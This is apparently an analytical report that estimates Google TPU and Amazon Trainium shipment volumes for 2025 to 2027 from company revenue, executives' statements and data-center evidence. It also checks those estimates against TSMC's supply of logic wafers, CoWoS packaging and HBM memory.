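The biggest change to the method is that the formula now needs the combined share of every TPU buyer, because Google's share no longer covers all TPUs. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Tan had disclosed Anthropic as the customer behind a $10 billion order for Google's TPUs. By August 2026, Broadcom was delivering v7s in large numbers to both Google and Anthropic. Broadcom expects Anthropic to be its largest XPU customer in 2027, so a forecaster who counts only Google's purchases could miss more than half of Broadcom's TPUs.

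Anthropic's TPU plans have also grown quickly. City AM's *Broadcom tightens grip on AI infrastructure with Anthropic, Google deal* reported that Anthropic would get about 3.5 gigawatts of TPU capacity from 2027. In September, Tan said Anthropic would deploy 5 gigawatts of Google's new TPU 8i in 2027 alone, after 1 gigawatt of v7s in 2026.

Google's accounts now include revenue from some of the same chips as Broadcom's. EconoTimes' *Evercore Sees Google TPU Sales Reaching $113 Billion in 2028* (2026) reports that Google Cloud began recording revenue from TPU system sales in the second quarter of 2026. The investment bank Evercore ISI expects TPU sales to outside customers to reach $75 billion in 2027. Adding a chip estimate based on those sales to one based on Broadcom's revenue would count some chips twice. Dividing the $75 billion by Broadcom's price per chip would also overestimate the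 number of chips, because system sales include other hardware and Google's profit.

When Broadcom sells whole racks, dividing the full price of a rack by the price of a chip gives too many chips, as with Nvidia's complete servers. If other parts made up a quarter of the rack's price, the estimate would be a third too high. Broadcom's executives warned in late 2025 that rack sales would lower the company's gross margin, according to Statementdog's *博通 (AVGO) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*.

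Financing figures are an even worse measure of chip spending. In June 2026, Broadcom and two investment firms closed a $35 billion financing for Anthropic's first gigawatt. On the September call, Bernstein analyst Stacy Rasgon calculated that Broadcom earns $11–12 billion per gigawatt. Treating the whole $35 billion as Broadcom revenue would overstate the number of chips about threefold.

### More customers and a second design partner

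Broadcom had six XPU customers by September 2026, including Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. OpenAI plans to deploy 1.3 gigawatts of its first custom chip, Jalapeño, in 2027. At Rasgon's rate, that would bring Broadcom about $15 billion. Meta plans 3 gigawatts through 2028, and if it deploys one gigawatt of that in 2027, Broadcom would receive another $11–12 billion. The two unnamed customers might contribute a few billion dollars more.

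Broadcom expects $115 billion of AI revenue in fiscal 2027, which runs from November 2026 to October 2027. Subtracting revenue from its other AI customers leaves about three quarters for TPUs and the networking sold with them, down from the 85% that Epoch AI assumed for early 2026. Using 85% would overstate the number of TPUs by about 13%.

Broadcom's accounts leave out the TPUs designed by MediaTek, a Taiwanese chip designer. Google's eighth generation has two lines, the 8i, designed by Broadcom, and the 8t, designed by MediaTek. A complete estimate therefore needs a second calculation based on MediaTek's revenue. The omission probably matters little for most of 2026. Tan said in September that Broadcom was shipping the 8i ahead of the 8t, even though work on the 8t had begun earlier. He had an interest in making a competitor look slow, but he was also describing chips that his company had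 already delivered.

The split between the two lines is still changing. On November 20, Ming-Chi Kuo, an analyst at TF International Securities, reported that Google had cut its 2027 orders for the 8i by about a million chips, mostly of a more expensive version. 界面新闻's *郭明錤：谷歌预计将调整TPU 8t与8i系列2027年出货比重* (2026) puts the cut at about 20% of the year's 8i shipments. If that means 20% of the earlier plan, planned shipments fell from about 5 million to 4 million.

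Kuo also expects Google to order more 8t chips, but the number is not settled. He attributes the change to Google's decision to prioritize computing power for frontier model development while chips and data center power are limited. Broadcom's revenue could therefore fall short of its outlook while Google's total TPU supply stays the same.

### Published forecasts for 2026 to 2028

In February 2026, UBS forecast 3.7 million TPU shipments for the year at $10,500–15,000 each, according to MEXC's *The AI Chip War Heats Up* (2026). Rallies' *DRAM Demand to Surge 27%, TPU Shipments May Exceed 35M Units* reported that unnamed analysts forecast 4.3 million shipments for 2026 and over 35 million for 2028. TechSpot's *Google plans to produce up to 15 million AI chips by 2028* (2026) reported a much lower figure for 2028, of up to 15 million.

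Duprey (2026) reported the largest forecast for 2027 in *Google TPU Volume Could Triple to 8.8 Million by 2027*. DIGITIMES's *2027年全球AI伺服器出貨將達465萬台 Google TPU伺服器佔比將破4成 超越NVIDIA* (2026) counts servers instead of chips and forecasts 4.65 million AI servers for 2027. More than 40% of them, or at least 1.86 million, would have TPUs.

| Date of report | Forecaster | Reported by | Year covered | Forecast |
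|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | UBS | MEXC | 2026 | 3.7 million TPUs |
| June 2026 | Unnamed analysts | Rallies | 2026 | 4.3 million TPUs |
| June 2026 | Unnamed analysts | Rallies | 2028 | Over 35 million TPUs |
| July 2026 | Google's reported plan | TechSpot | 2028 | Up to 15 million TPUs |
| August 2026 | Not named | Duprey | 2027 | 8.8 million TPUs |
| November 2026 | Ming-Chi Kuo | 界面新闻 | 2027 | About 4 million TPU 8i chips (implied) |
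| November 2026 | DIGITIMES | DIGITIMES | 2027 | Over 1.86 million TPU servers |

Broadcom's revenue makes the forecasts for 2026 look too high. Even at UBS's lowest price, 3.7 million TPUs would cost $39 billion, nearly all of Broadcom's estimated XPU revenue for the fiscal year. That would leave almost no revenue from chips for Meta and OpenAI. UBS may have been counting chips at an earlier stage of production, which would explain part of the difference.

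The 35 million figure for 2028 is harder to defend. At $12,000 each, those TPUs would cost $420 billion, but Broadcom's outlook for all its AI products in fiscal 2028 is $230 billion, so MediaTek would have to supply about half of the chips or more. Google's reported plan for 15 million is more realistic. If output grew by the same percentage each year from 2.7 million in 2026 to 15 million in 2028, it would be about 6.4 million in 2027.

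The number of TPUs implied by the DIGITIMES forecast depends on how many chips it assumes are in each server. Four chips per server would mean at least 7.4 million TPUs, and eight would mean nearly 15 million. The lower figure is close to the other forecasts for 2027, while the higher one would reach Google's reported 2028 maximum a year early.

### A range for 2027

Broadcom's $115 billion outlook is up from "more than $100 billion" three months earlier. Fierce Network's *Broadcom predicts AI chip revenue to double in 2027* reports that the company has already secured the supply to meet it. Tan said demand was even higher, but that he had kept the figure conservative because some customers' data centers might not be ready in time.

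The outlook covers fiscal 2027, which begins two months before calendar 2027. Broadcom expects AI revenue to double again in fiscal 2028, to $230 billion. If growth is steady, moving the 12-month period two months later to match calendar 2027 multiplies revenue by 2^(2/12), a 12% increase, to about $129 billion.

The middle case uses that revenue. The low case uses $115 billion, roughly what would remain if Kuo's reported cut came entirely out of Broadcom's expected sales. In the high case, Broadcom finds enough extra supply to reach $140 billion. All three keep the XPU share at 73%, since Broadcom expects networking to grow as fast as XPUs.

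The price in the middle case is $14,500, above the roughly $13,000 implied for the August quarter. The 8i has more memory than the v7, and Broadcom says memory costs are rising. At $15 per gigabyte and a 60% margin, each extra 50 GB would add about $1,900 to the price.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom's AI revenue, calendar 2027 | $115 billion | $129 billion | $140 billion |
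| XPU share | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| TPU share of XPU revenue | 70% | 75% | 80% |
| Average price | $16,500 | $14,500 | $13,000 |
| TPUs from Broadcom | 3.6 million | 4.9 million | 6.3 million |
| TPUs designed by MediaTek | 0.8 million | 1.5 million | 2.5 million |
| Total TPUs | 4.4 million | 6.4 million | 8.8 million |

Kuo's report implies about 4 million 8i chips after the cut. The middle estimate for Broadcom is compatible with that figure because Broadcom may also deliver some v7s in early 2027. The estimate is also large enough to include Anthropic's 5 gigawatts. At Rasgon's revenue per gigawatt and the middle case's price, those would contain about 2.9 million TPUs, nearly three fifths of Broadcom's total.

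The middle total is lower than both the 8.8 million reported by Duprey and the 7.4 million or more implied by DIGITIMES's server count, at four chips per server. Reaching 7.4 million would take about a million more MediaTek chips. That is possible, but the forecasts for 2026 were too high, and Duprey's article appeared before Kuo reported the cut to the 8i.

MediaTek's output is the least certain part of the range. Its three values are assumptions, and moving from the lowest to the highest adds 1.7 million TPUs to the total. Lowering the average price from $16,500 to $13,000 in the middle case adds about 1.2 million, and raising Broadcom's revenue from $115 billion to $140 billion adds about 0.9 million.

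## Estimating Amazon Trainium volumes from scattered disclosures

Neither revenue method works for Trainium. Amazon has so far kept the chips in its own data centers, so there are no chip sales to divide by a price. Its spending is also little help, because its second-quarter results (Amazon, 2026) report $54.2 billion for purchases of property and equipment without listing chips separately. The annual totals also include robots and satellites, according to D'Innocenzio (2026) in *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*.

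Trainium is also too cheap to stand out in that total. At SemiAnalysis's estimate of $4,000 each, the 1.1 million Trainium2 chips that Amazon probably received in 2025 cost $4.4 billion, or about 3% of the year's $128 billion in capital spending. The low price is plausible because Amazon owns the chip's designer, Annapurna Labs, and pays a much smaller profit margin than Nvidia's customers do.

The accounts of Amazon's design partners, Marvell and Alchip, can't be used to estimate Trainium volumes the way Broadcom's are used for the TPU, because their small income from Trainium is mixed with income from other customers. Epoch AI uses Nvidia's inventory to estimate recent production, but it can't do the same for Amazon because outside partners handle the manufacturing.

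### What forecasters can count

| Evidence | What it measures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon's statements | Chips "landed" or "installed" | Vague wording and dates |
| Large data centers | Chips running at particular sites | Leaves out the rest of the fleet |
| Analysts' production estimates | Packages made at TSMC | Runs about eight weeks ahead of deliveries |

The data-center method starts with satellite images, which show how many buildings are finished and how much cooling equipment they have. A forecaster can use these to estimate the site's power, then divide by the power per chip to get the number of chips. Epoch AI combined satellite analysis with Amazon's statements to study two sites in Project Rainier, the group of data centers that Amazon built for the AI developer Anthropic. It estimated that at the end of 2025 the site in New Carlisle, Indiana, had 714,000 Trainium2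 chips and the one in Madison, Mississippi, had 320,000. At 871 watts of IT power per chip, those chips would need about 620 and 280 megawatts, respectively.

Getting from two sites to Amazon's whole fleet takes two more estimates:

total Trainium2 = chips at the two sites ÷ (the sites' share of Anthropic's chips × Anthropic's share of all chips)

Epoch AI used 70–85% for the first share, because SemiAnalysis had estimated that Anthropic's Trainium capacity in early 2025, mostly before these sites opened, was about 15% of its year-end capacity. Epoch AI used 60–90% for the second, which it calls a rough guess. SemiAnalysis had reported that Anthropic was the only large outside user of Trainium2 and needed far more of it than Amazon did.

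### The 2.5 million estimate

In early January 2026, Epoch AI used this kind of evidence to estimate that Amazon had 2.5 million Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025. A month later, Amazon said that 1.4 million had landed, which means the estimate was too high by a factor of about 1.8.

Epoch AI's current model gives 1.9 million, with a 90% interval of 1.3 to 2.7 million. The table starts from the midpoints of the model's two share ranges, which give a slightly lower total, and then changes one input at a time.

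| Assumption | Total Trainium2 |
|---|---|
| Starting case | 1.78 million |
| Anthropic has 60% of all chips | 2.22 million |
| Anthropic has 90% of all chips | 1.48 million |
| The sites have 70% of Anthropic's chips | 1.97 million |
| The sites have 85% of Anthropic's chips | 1.62 million |
| New Carlisle has 500,000 chips | 1.41 million |
| New Carlisle has 1 million chips | 2.27 million |
| Madison has no Trainium2 chips | 1.23 million |

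The last row is there because Amazon has confirmed Trainium2 only at New Carlisle. Epoch AI thinks Madison probably uses it too.

No single change brings the total to 2.5 million. With these site counts, a total that high would mean the two sites held only 41% of all Trainium2 chips, which requires both shares to be near the bottom of their ranges. Amazon's total implies that the sites held 74%. Epoch AI's estimate is therefore most likely too high because it assumed too many chips were outside these two sites.

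The site counts may also have been too high. Amazon had planned for one million chips by the end of 2025, and 金融界's *亚马逊(AMZN.US)AI布局全面提速* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude models now run on more than one million Trainium2s. If Anthropic already had a million at the end of 2025, it had 71% of Amazon's total, close to the middle of Epoch AI's range. About 850,000 of them would have been at the two sites, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of 1.03 million. On these figures, roughly 800,000 of the excess comes from the shares and about 300,000 from the site counts.

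### What "landed" may mean

Amazon's count is also uncertain, but not by nearly enough to make the first estimate plausible. In the same sentence, Amazon called Trainium2 "fully subscribed", which suggests that the 1.4 million chips were running and not just delivered. Garman's statement in December 2026 that Trainium4 systems would "start landing in production" weakly suggests the opposite, because "in production" would be redundant if "landing" already meant that the chips were in use.

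It is also unclear what date the figure covers. Amazon published it on February 5, outside the quarterly financial section, so it probably includes chips that arrived in January. At its late-2025 rate, Amazon would have received about 130,000 chips in those five weeks. But if "landed" means running, the figure leaves out chips that Amazon had received but not yet switched on. Because the first error would make the figure too high and the second too low, Epoch AI keeps 1.4 million as its central estimate for the end of 2025 and suggests an error margin of about 10%.

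Analysts' production estimates came much closer. In February 2025, Morgan Stanley forecast that TSMC would make 1.1 million Trainium2 packages that year. Adding about 300,000 for 2024 gives 1.4 million.

### Spreading the total over time

SemiAnalysis estimated that Trainium2 production was about four times as high in 2025 as in 2024, and that the first half of 2025 accounted for 40–45% of the year. Epoch AI applied these proportions to Amazon's total and assumed steady growth of 11–22% a quarter. Growth near the middle of that range gives the following deliveries:

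| Period | Trainium2 chips |
|---|---|
| 2024 | 300,000 |
| Q1 2025 | 215,000 |
| Q2 2025 | 250,000 |
| Q3 2025 | 295,000 |
| Q4 2025 | 340,000 |

This timeline is another reason to doubt the site counts. Epoch AI estimated that the two Rainier sites had 750,000 chips by the middle of 2025, but the table shows only 765,000 delivered in total by then. That would have left almost none for Amazon's own services or for the capacity that Anthropic had before Rainier. Either the sites had fewer chips or Amazon received its chips earlier than the timeline assumes.

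The totals exclude Amazon's older chips, Trainium1 and Inferentia. Estimates of their 2024 volume range from 200,000 to one million, but each chip has about 30% of a Trainium2's computing power, so even one million would make up less than a fifth of the combined total.

Epoch AI also left out Trainium3 at first, because Amazon had not given a volume. The best available number was Morgan Stanley's forecast of 180,000 packages for 2025, but it was a year old and covered packaging rather than deliveries. If Amazon had received all of them by December, its Trainium computing power would have been about 25% higher.

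The real omission was probably much smaller. CRN's *Amazon Q3 Results* (2025) reported that Amazon expected only a preview of Trainium3 at the end of 2025, with fuller volumes in early 2026. Amazon later said that the chip "just started shipping at the start of 2026". Leaving Trainium3 out was reasonable for 2025 but would be a serious error for 2026.

### Amazon's 2026 chip counts

In its first-quarter results, Amazon (2026) said it had landed more than 2.1 million AI chips over the previous 12 months, more than half of them Trainium. This means at least 1.05 million were Trainium chips. The timeline lists 885,000 for the last three quarters of 2025. If Amazon received another 340,000 in early 2026, the total would be about 1.2 million, or 58% of 2.1 million, which is consistent with Amazon's statement.

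*Amazon Q3 Earnings* (Millward, 2026) reports a newer figure from the October earnings call, where Jassy said AWS was installing an AI accelerator about every 14 seconds. That equals about 2.25 million accelerators a year, counting every make of chip. Subtracting the one million Nvidia GPUs a year that Amazon plans to add leaves about 1.25 million Trainiums.

The word "about" makes this estimate imprecise. One chip every 13 seconds would be 2.43 million a year and one every 15 seconds would be 2.10 million, so annual Trainium volume could be from 1.1 to 1.4 million. That is at most modestly above the 1.1 million of 2025. Computing power has grown much faster than the number of chips because each Trainium3 provides nearly twice the H100e of a Trainium2. If nearly all the new chips are Trainium3s, the current rate is about 1.6 million H100e a year, more than double 2025's H100e total.

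### Why rental revenue gives no chip count

Amazon also publishes a revenue run rate for its chip business, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. It was over $10 billion in February 2026, $20 billion in April and $25 billion in July. The February figure covered Trainium and Graviton, Amazon's CPU. The April figure also included Nitro, its line of networking and security chips, so part of the apparent doubling may come from the wider definition.

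Dividing $25 billion by $4,000 per chip gives 6.25 million chips, roughly three times as many Trainium2s and Trainium3s as Amazon had probably received by July. The calculation would still be wrong if the Graviton and Nitro revenue were removed, because Amazon rents its chips out and earns revenue from each one every year, whereas a chip vendor records each sale once. At an illustrative $1 an hour, a fully used chip would earn $8,760 a year, more than twice what Amazon paid for it. The rent also has to cover electricity, buildings and Amazon's profit.

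Rental revenue is also a poor guide to when chips were delivered. Trainium2 revenue grew 150% in the third quarter of 2025, when Project Rainier was coming online, but cumulative chip deliveries rose only about 39%, according to the timeline. Much of the extra revenue probably came from chips that had arrived earlier and were only then entering service.

Amazon reported a $20 billion run rate for its chip business in early 2026. Belcourt, a website with machine-written earnings reviews, reports that the run rate would have been $50 billion if the business had been a stand-alone company selling the same chips.

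Forecasters may be able to estimate Trainium volumes from revenue once Amazon starts selling Trainium3 to outside buyers. Xie and colleagues report that Annapurna now has its own profit and loss accounts outside AWS, but Amazon would still need to publish chip sales separately from rental income.

### What the large contracts imply

OpenAI has committed to use about two gigawatts of Trainium capacity, starting in 2027, and Anthropic will get up to five gigawatts of current and future Trainium chips. To convert this power into chip counts, a forecaster can assume that each Trainium3 uses 1.2 kilowatts of IT power. This is more than for a Trainium2 because the Trainium3 is faster and has more memory.

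Each Trainium4 will need considerably more power. Haranas quotes Garman saying it will be twice as power-efficient as Trainium3. If he was comparing 8-bit speed, which should be three to five times Trainium3's, each chip will draw 1.5 to 2.5 times as much power. If it draws twice as much, OpenAI's two gigawatts could power 1.7 million Trainium3s or 830,000 Trainium4s.

The contracts don't specify how much of this capacity Amazon will deliver in 2027, and Anthropic's five gigawatts may include chips that are already running. They do show that demand is unlikely to limit deliveries. In February, Amazon expected customers to commit to nearly all of its Trainium3 supply by mid-2026, and customers have already reserved much of Trainium4.

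### A range for 2027

The October installation rate is the best starting point for estimating 2027 volumes because it is recent and covers the whole company. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" in 2027 than the $220 billion it planned for 2026, and Jassy expects AWS sales to grow by about 40%. The number of chips should grow more slowly than spending because newer chips cost more. At $15 per gigabyte, a Trainium4's memory alone would cost $4,320, which is more than a Trainium2 costs.

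The low case assumes that higher prices absorb all of the extra spending. The middle and high cases assume that Amazon installs 25% and 50% more accelerators than at the October rate. All three subtract one million Nvidia GPUs.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| All accelerators | 2.25 million | 2.8 million | 3.4 million |
| Trainium3 | 1.2 million | 1.6 million | 2.0 million |
| Trainium4 | 50,000 | 200,000 | 400,000 |
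| Total Trainium | 1.25 million | 1.8 million | 2.4 million |
| H100e | 1.7–1.8 million | 2.8–3.3 million | 4.1–5.1 million |

The Trainium4 figures are small because the first systems will reach production only in the second half of the year. In early 2026, Jassy put broad availability about 18 months away, which would be around autumn 2027. The middle case of 200,000 is similar to Morgan Stanley's forecast for Trainium3 in its launch year and somewhat below the 300,000 Trainium2s of 2024. A one-quarter delay could push Trainium4 volume close to the low case.

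Even so, in the middle case Trainium4 makes up 11% of the chips but 27–38% of the computing power measured in H100e, depending on whether its 8-bit speed is three or five times Trainium3's.

The estimate also depends heavily on the number of Nvidia GPUs. If Amazon installed 1.2 million instead of one million and its total stayed the same, the middle case would fall to 1.6 million Trainium chips.

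The range leaves out the SRAM chips in Trainium3SR. It also leaves out Trainium3s that Amazon sells to other companies, since AWS would not install them. These sales should add little in 2027. According to the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, Jassy said Amazon intends to start them at the end of the year.

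## How many chips the shared factories can make

The ranges for Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon come from separate evidence, so a forecaster still has to check whether the factories these companies share can produce the combined total. This requires estimating how much of each input the factories supply in a year and how much of it one chip uses.

### Estimating the supply of each input

TSMC does not publish the number of logic wafers it makes, but it reports each quarter how much wafer revenue came from each manufacturing node. Dividing that revenue by a price gives a number of wafers:

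global wafers = TSMC's revenue from the node ÷ (price per wafer × TSMC's share of world output)

In the last quarter of 2025, TSMC earned $8.01 billion from 3 nm wafers. At Epoch AI's central estimate of $20,000 per wafer, that is about 400,000 wafers. Epoch AI assumes that TSMC makes 90% of the world's most advanced wafers, so it estimates a global total of 445,000 wafers for the quarter.

The assumed wafer price of $20,000 is the weakest part of this estimate. Epoch AI's method gives 1.28 million TSMC wafers at 3 nm for 2025, 8% more than SemiAnalysis's count, possibly because the true average price was higher. Zeng (2026), in *AI Compute Boom Propels Foundry 2.0 Market to USD 360 billion*, reports that TSMC has raised wafer prices by more than 5%, and Sohail (2026), in *TSMC Plans To Raise Semiconductor Prices By 10% In 2027*, reports that it plans to raise them again. Still using $20,000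 after both increases would overcount wafers by at least 15%.

Analysts estimate how many wafers TSMC can package per month with CoWoS at the end of each year. To get annual capacity, Epoch AI draws a straight line between these year-end estimates and adds up the months. The estimates are 35,000–40,000 for the end of 2024 and 65,000–75,000 for the end of 2025. Their midpoints imply an average of 53,750 wafers a month in 2025, or 645,000 for the year. Multiplying the year-end rate of 70,000 by twelve would give 840,000, which is 30% too high.

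For HBM, Epoch AI starts with one memory maker and scales up:

global HBM market = the maker's HBM revenue ÷ its share of the market

Epoch AI estimates the size of the HBM market by dividing a company's HBM revenue by its market share. If a company with a 20% share earned $2 billion from HBM, for example, the whole market would be $10 billion. Epoch AI takes the revenue from SK Hynix and Micron disclosures and the market shares from Counterpoint Research. It then checks the quarterly results against Micron's estimates of the annual market, $18 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025. It trusts the annual totals more than any one quarter, because Counterpoint's market shares may be wrong.

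These methods give the following world supply for 2025. The CoWoS column uses the midpoints above.

| Quarter | 3 nm wafers | 5 nm-class wafers | CoWoS wafers | HBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 | 271,000 | 491,000 | 125,000 | $6.5 billion |
| Q2 | 335,000 | 592,000 | 149,000 | $7.9 billion |
| Q3 | 369,000 | 686,000 | 173,000 | $9.5 billion |
| Q4 | 445,000 | 640,000 | 198,000 | $11.2 billion |
| Year | 1.42 million | 2.41 million | 645,000 | $35.1 billion |

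### One chip through the three conversions

The next step is to convert packages into the inputs they require:

logic wafers = packages × dies per package ÷ (dies per wafer × die yield × packaging yield)

CoWoS wafers = packages ÷ (packages per wafer × packaging yield)

HBM cost = packages × gigabytes per package × price per gigabyte ÷ packaging yield

Die yield is the share of dies that pass testing, and packaging yield is the share of packages that survive assembly. Packaging yield appears in all three formulas because a failed package wastes the dies and memory inside it as well as its space on the CoWoS wafer.

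Nvidia's B200 is a good example because its parts are well documented. TechInsights' *NVIDIA Blackwell B200 High Performance Interconnect and Packaging Analysis* (2025), a teardown of a chip from a working server, found two computing dies and eight HBM stacks. Each die is close to the largest size that chipmaking equipment can print. Epoch AI estimates that each die is about 800 mm², a wafer costs $17,000 and the die yield is 60%.

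The number of dies per wafer can be calculated from the chip's cost. Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* puts the B200's two dies at $900, or $450 each. At that cost, a $17,000 wafer produces about 38 good dies, or about 63 in total at a 60% yield. This is close to the number that would physically fit, which is about 62 on a 300 mm wafer after allowing for the edges.

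The example uses a packaging yield of 80% for the B200, the midpoint of Epoch AI's 65–95% range. Roughly 16 packages fit on a CoWoS wafer, an estimate based on the size of the parts. Each package's dies and memory stacks cover about 2,570 mm² and, with gaps between them, need a square about 53 mm on each side.

| Input | Yield or cost | Needed for one million B200s | Share of 2025 supply | B200s from the entire 2025 supply |
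|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 nm-class logic wafers | 15.1 good chips per wafer | 66,000 wafers | 2.7% | 36 million |
| CoWoS wafers | 12.8 good chips per wafer | 78,000 wafers | 12% | 8.3 million |
| HBM | $3,600 per good chip | $3.6 billion | 10% | 9.8 million |

The scarcest input limits how many chips the factories can make. If every factory had made only B200s in 2025, packaging would have run out first, after about 8.3 million chips.

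That ceiling depends heavily on packaging yield, falling to 6.7 million at a 65% yield and rising to 9.8 million at 95%. Packaging yields have improved since Blackwell's early production. At the yield Chen (2026) reports in *TSMC CoWoS yields top 98% as capacity expands*, each wafer would produce over a fifth more B200s than in the example. Die yield has no effect on the B200 ceiling within any plausible range.

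Nvidia's switch from the B200 to the B300 makes HBM, instead of packaging, the input that runs out first, even with no change in memory production. The B300 has the same number of computing dies but 288 GB of memory instead of 192 GB, so at the same price and yield it needs $5,400 of HBM. The 2025 memory supply would be enough for only 6.5 million chips, while packaging would still allow about 8.3 million.

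### Matching production with sales

Epoch AI defines its manufacturing lags to match its supply estimates. The lags are about ten weeks for logic and eight for packaging and HBM. TSMC books wafer revenue on shipment, so Epoch AI counts a logic wafer when TSMC finishes it. CoWoS figures measure the capacity of a production line, so Epoch AI counts a package when it enters the line.

TSMC finishes logic wafers ten weeks before the chips are sold, so 77% of the logic for a quarter's sales is finished in the previous quarter. For calendar 2027 sales, TSMC finishes the logic wafers from late October 2026 to late October 2027, and packaging runs from early November 2026 to early November 2027.

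Because capacity is growing, this shift lowers the supply available for a given year's sales. TSMC had about 645,000 wafers of CoWoS capacity in 2025, but an earlier Epoch AI estimate puts the capacity behind chips sold that year at 580,000–625,000. The logic lag is less certain than the packaging lag, and Epoch AI has used 10, 12 and 16 weeks for it on different pages. This uncertainty mattered little when accelerators used a small share of the logic supply, but it matters more now that 3 nm wafers are scarce.

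Some chips use factory capacity but remain unsold months later. The roughly 700,000 H200s that Nvidia reportedly held at the end of 2025 contained about 99 million gigabytes of HBM. At $15 per gigabyte, that memory was worth $1.5 billion, or 4% of the year's HBM supply. A top-down check based only on sales would miss it and underestimate how busy the factories were.

A forecaster estimates the number of unsold chips by dividing the value of the inventory by the production cost per chip, because companies record inventory at cost. Nvidia wrote down $1.9 billion of H20 inventory after the 2025 export restrictions. Dividing that by Epoch AI's estimate of the production cost gives 600,000–700,000 chips, which agrees with independent reports. Dividing by the H20's selling price of about $12,200 would give only 156,000.

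Unfinished chips are harder to count because they may have used some inputs but not others. A tested die waiting for packaging has used part of a logic wafer but no CoWoS capacity or HBM. Epoch AI assumes that about 70% of Nvidia's unfinished GPU inventory in January 2026 had reached packaging, based on how long a chip spends at each stage. It also assigns most of that inventory to the last quarter of 2025, which probably overstates how tight supply was at the end of the year, because Nvidia's accounts run almost four weeks into 2026.

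### What the four designers used in 2025

After these adjustments, Epoch AI estimates that the four designers used about 87% of TSMC's CoWoS capacity, 90% of the world's HBM by value and 10% of its advanced logic wafers. Nvidia alone used about 377,000 CoWoS wafers. The earlier Epoch AI page used older assumptions about timing and inventory, and gave shares of about 12% for logic and over 90% for both CoWoS and HBM.

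Amazon's CoWoS share in the table below is what remains after subtracting the other three shares. The last column gives TrendForce's HBM estimates, as Epoch AI reports them.

| Designer | CoWoS | HBM | HBM according to TrendForce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 59% | 69% | 68% |
| Google | 13% | 8% | 9% |
| AMD | 9% | 7% | 10% |
| Amazon | 7% | 6% | 8% |
| All four | 87% | 90% | 95% |

The two HBM estimates nearly agree on Nvidia and differ by up to three percentage points for each of the others. In total, Epoch AI's figures leave 10% of the world's HBM for everyone else, while TrendForce's leave 5%. Epoch AI's estimates for Google and Amazon may be too low because it has no data on memory that their manufacturing partners had bought but not yet used.

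JP Morgan's estimates allow a similar comparison for packaging:

| CoWoS wafers | Epoch AI | JP Morgan |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, 2024 | 187,000 | 192,000 |
| AMD, 2024 | 49,000 | 45,000 |
| AMD, 2025 | 55,000 | 52,000 |
| Google, 2024 | 51,000 | 70,000 |
| Google, 2025 | 81,000 | 96,000 |

JP Morgan's and Epoch AI's estimates for Nvidia and AMD are within 10% of each other. They differ much more for Google, but JP Morgan's figures there are for Broadcom, which also designs chips for Meta and others. Global Semi Research put Google's 2025 use at about 80,000 wafers, almost exactly Epoch AI's figure.

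This agreement is good evidence that the bottom-up chip counts are roughly right, although the analysts may share some sources. SemiWiki's estimates of customer shares also match Epoch AI's, but this match is weaker evidence because Epoch AI takes some of its capacity figures from SemiWiki.

### What the unexplained remainder means

The four designers' chips account for all but about 84,000 wafers, or 13%, of the 2025 CoWoS supply. Accelerators from Meta, Microsoft, Tesla and others, which Epoch AI does not track, probably account for part of the remainder. Some capacity may have been idle while TSMC was starting up new lines. The rest may be parts held by manufacturing partners, or errors in the estimates. TSMC therefore could not necessarily have used the remainder to package another million B200s.

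The remaining logic wafers made up about 90% of the supply, and most of them went into phones, PCs and other products.

A sudden change in the remainder can still be informative. In the last quarter of 2024, Epoch AI could not assign 36% of the world's HBM, worth about $2.65 billion, to the four designers. Chinese companies were stockpiling memory before US export controls took effect. SemiAnalysis estimated that Samsung shipped seven million stacks to China that December. If most of those stacks held 16 GB and cost $12–15 per gigabyte, the shipments were worth $1.3–1.7 billion, more than half of the remainder. In the next quarter, the unassigned share fell to 15%.

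An error in chip counts or timing could push estimated use up to the supply limit, so a remainder of zero would not prove that the four designers had used all the supply. The CoWoS estimate for early 2025 is especially sensitive to such errors. Estimated use was 99% of supply, so use exceeded supply in many of Epoch AI's simulations. Annual remainders deserve more weight because timing errors partly cancel out over a year.

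### From packaging to memory to 3 nm wafers

Packaging was the tightest input in late 2024. The four designers used an estimated 98% of TSMC's CoWoS packaging capacity in the last quarter of 2024 and 99% in the first quarter of 2025. TSMC then added packaging lines quickly, and the designers' share fell to between 83% and 86% for the rest of 2025.

HBM became scarcer over the same period. The four designers used about two thirds of the supply in 2024 and 97% by the last quarter of 2025. Nvidia's purchases nearly tripled in value while the whole market doubled, mainly because Blackwell chips carry much more memory than Hopper chips. Export controls also removed most Chinese demand, which freed memory for US companies.

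Logic wafers were the main limit on AI chip production by March 2026, according to *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026). Nvidia's Rubin, Google's TPU v7 and Amazon's Trainium3 all use TSMC's 3 nm process, whereas most accelerators sold in 2025 used older ones. Chiam and colleagues estimated that AI would take just under 60% of TSMC's 3 nm output in 2026 and 86% in 2027.

These percentages are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's 10% for 2025. Epoch AI counts only accelerators and divides by all 3 nm and 5 nm wafers, while Chiam and colleagues also count the accompanying CPUs and networking chips and divide by 3 nm wafers alone. AI's use of advanced logic has grown rapidly, but the sixfold gap between the figures overstates one year's growth.

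The other chips sold with an accelerator can greatly affect a top-down estimate. Chiam and colleagues calculate that moving a quarter of 2026 smartphone wafers to accelerators, about 109,000 wafers, would allow 700,000 more Rubins or 1.5 million more TPU v7s. That is six or seven Rubins per wafer, less than half the figure of fifteen for the B200. The Rubin figure may be lower because it includes the 3 nm CPUs and switches that Nvidia sells with each Rubin. If so, a forecaster who counted only the Rubin dies would overestimate how many complete systems the wafers could support.

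Phone makers have limited room to give up more wafers, because if AI takes 86% of 3 nm output in 2027, only 14% is left for all other products. TSMC can convert some 5 nm lines to 3 nm, since the two processes share 85–90% of their tools, according to the think tank IFP's study of chip exports, *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026). But those lines also make Blackwell dies, so converting them would increase Rubin production partly at Blackwell's expense. Entirely new capacity needs new cleanrooms, and Chiam and colleagues expect TSMC to fall short of demand for two years.

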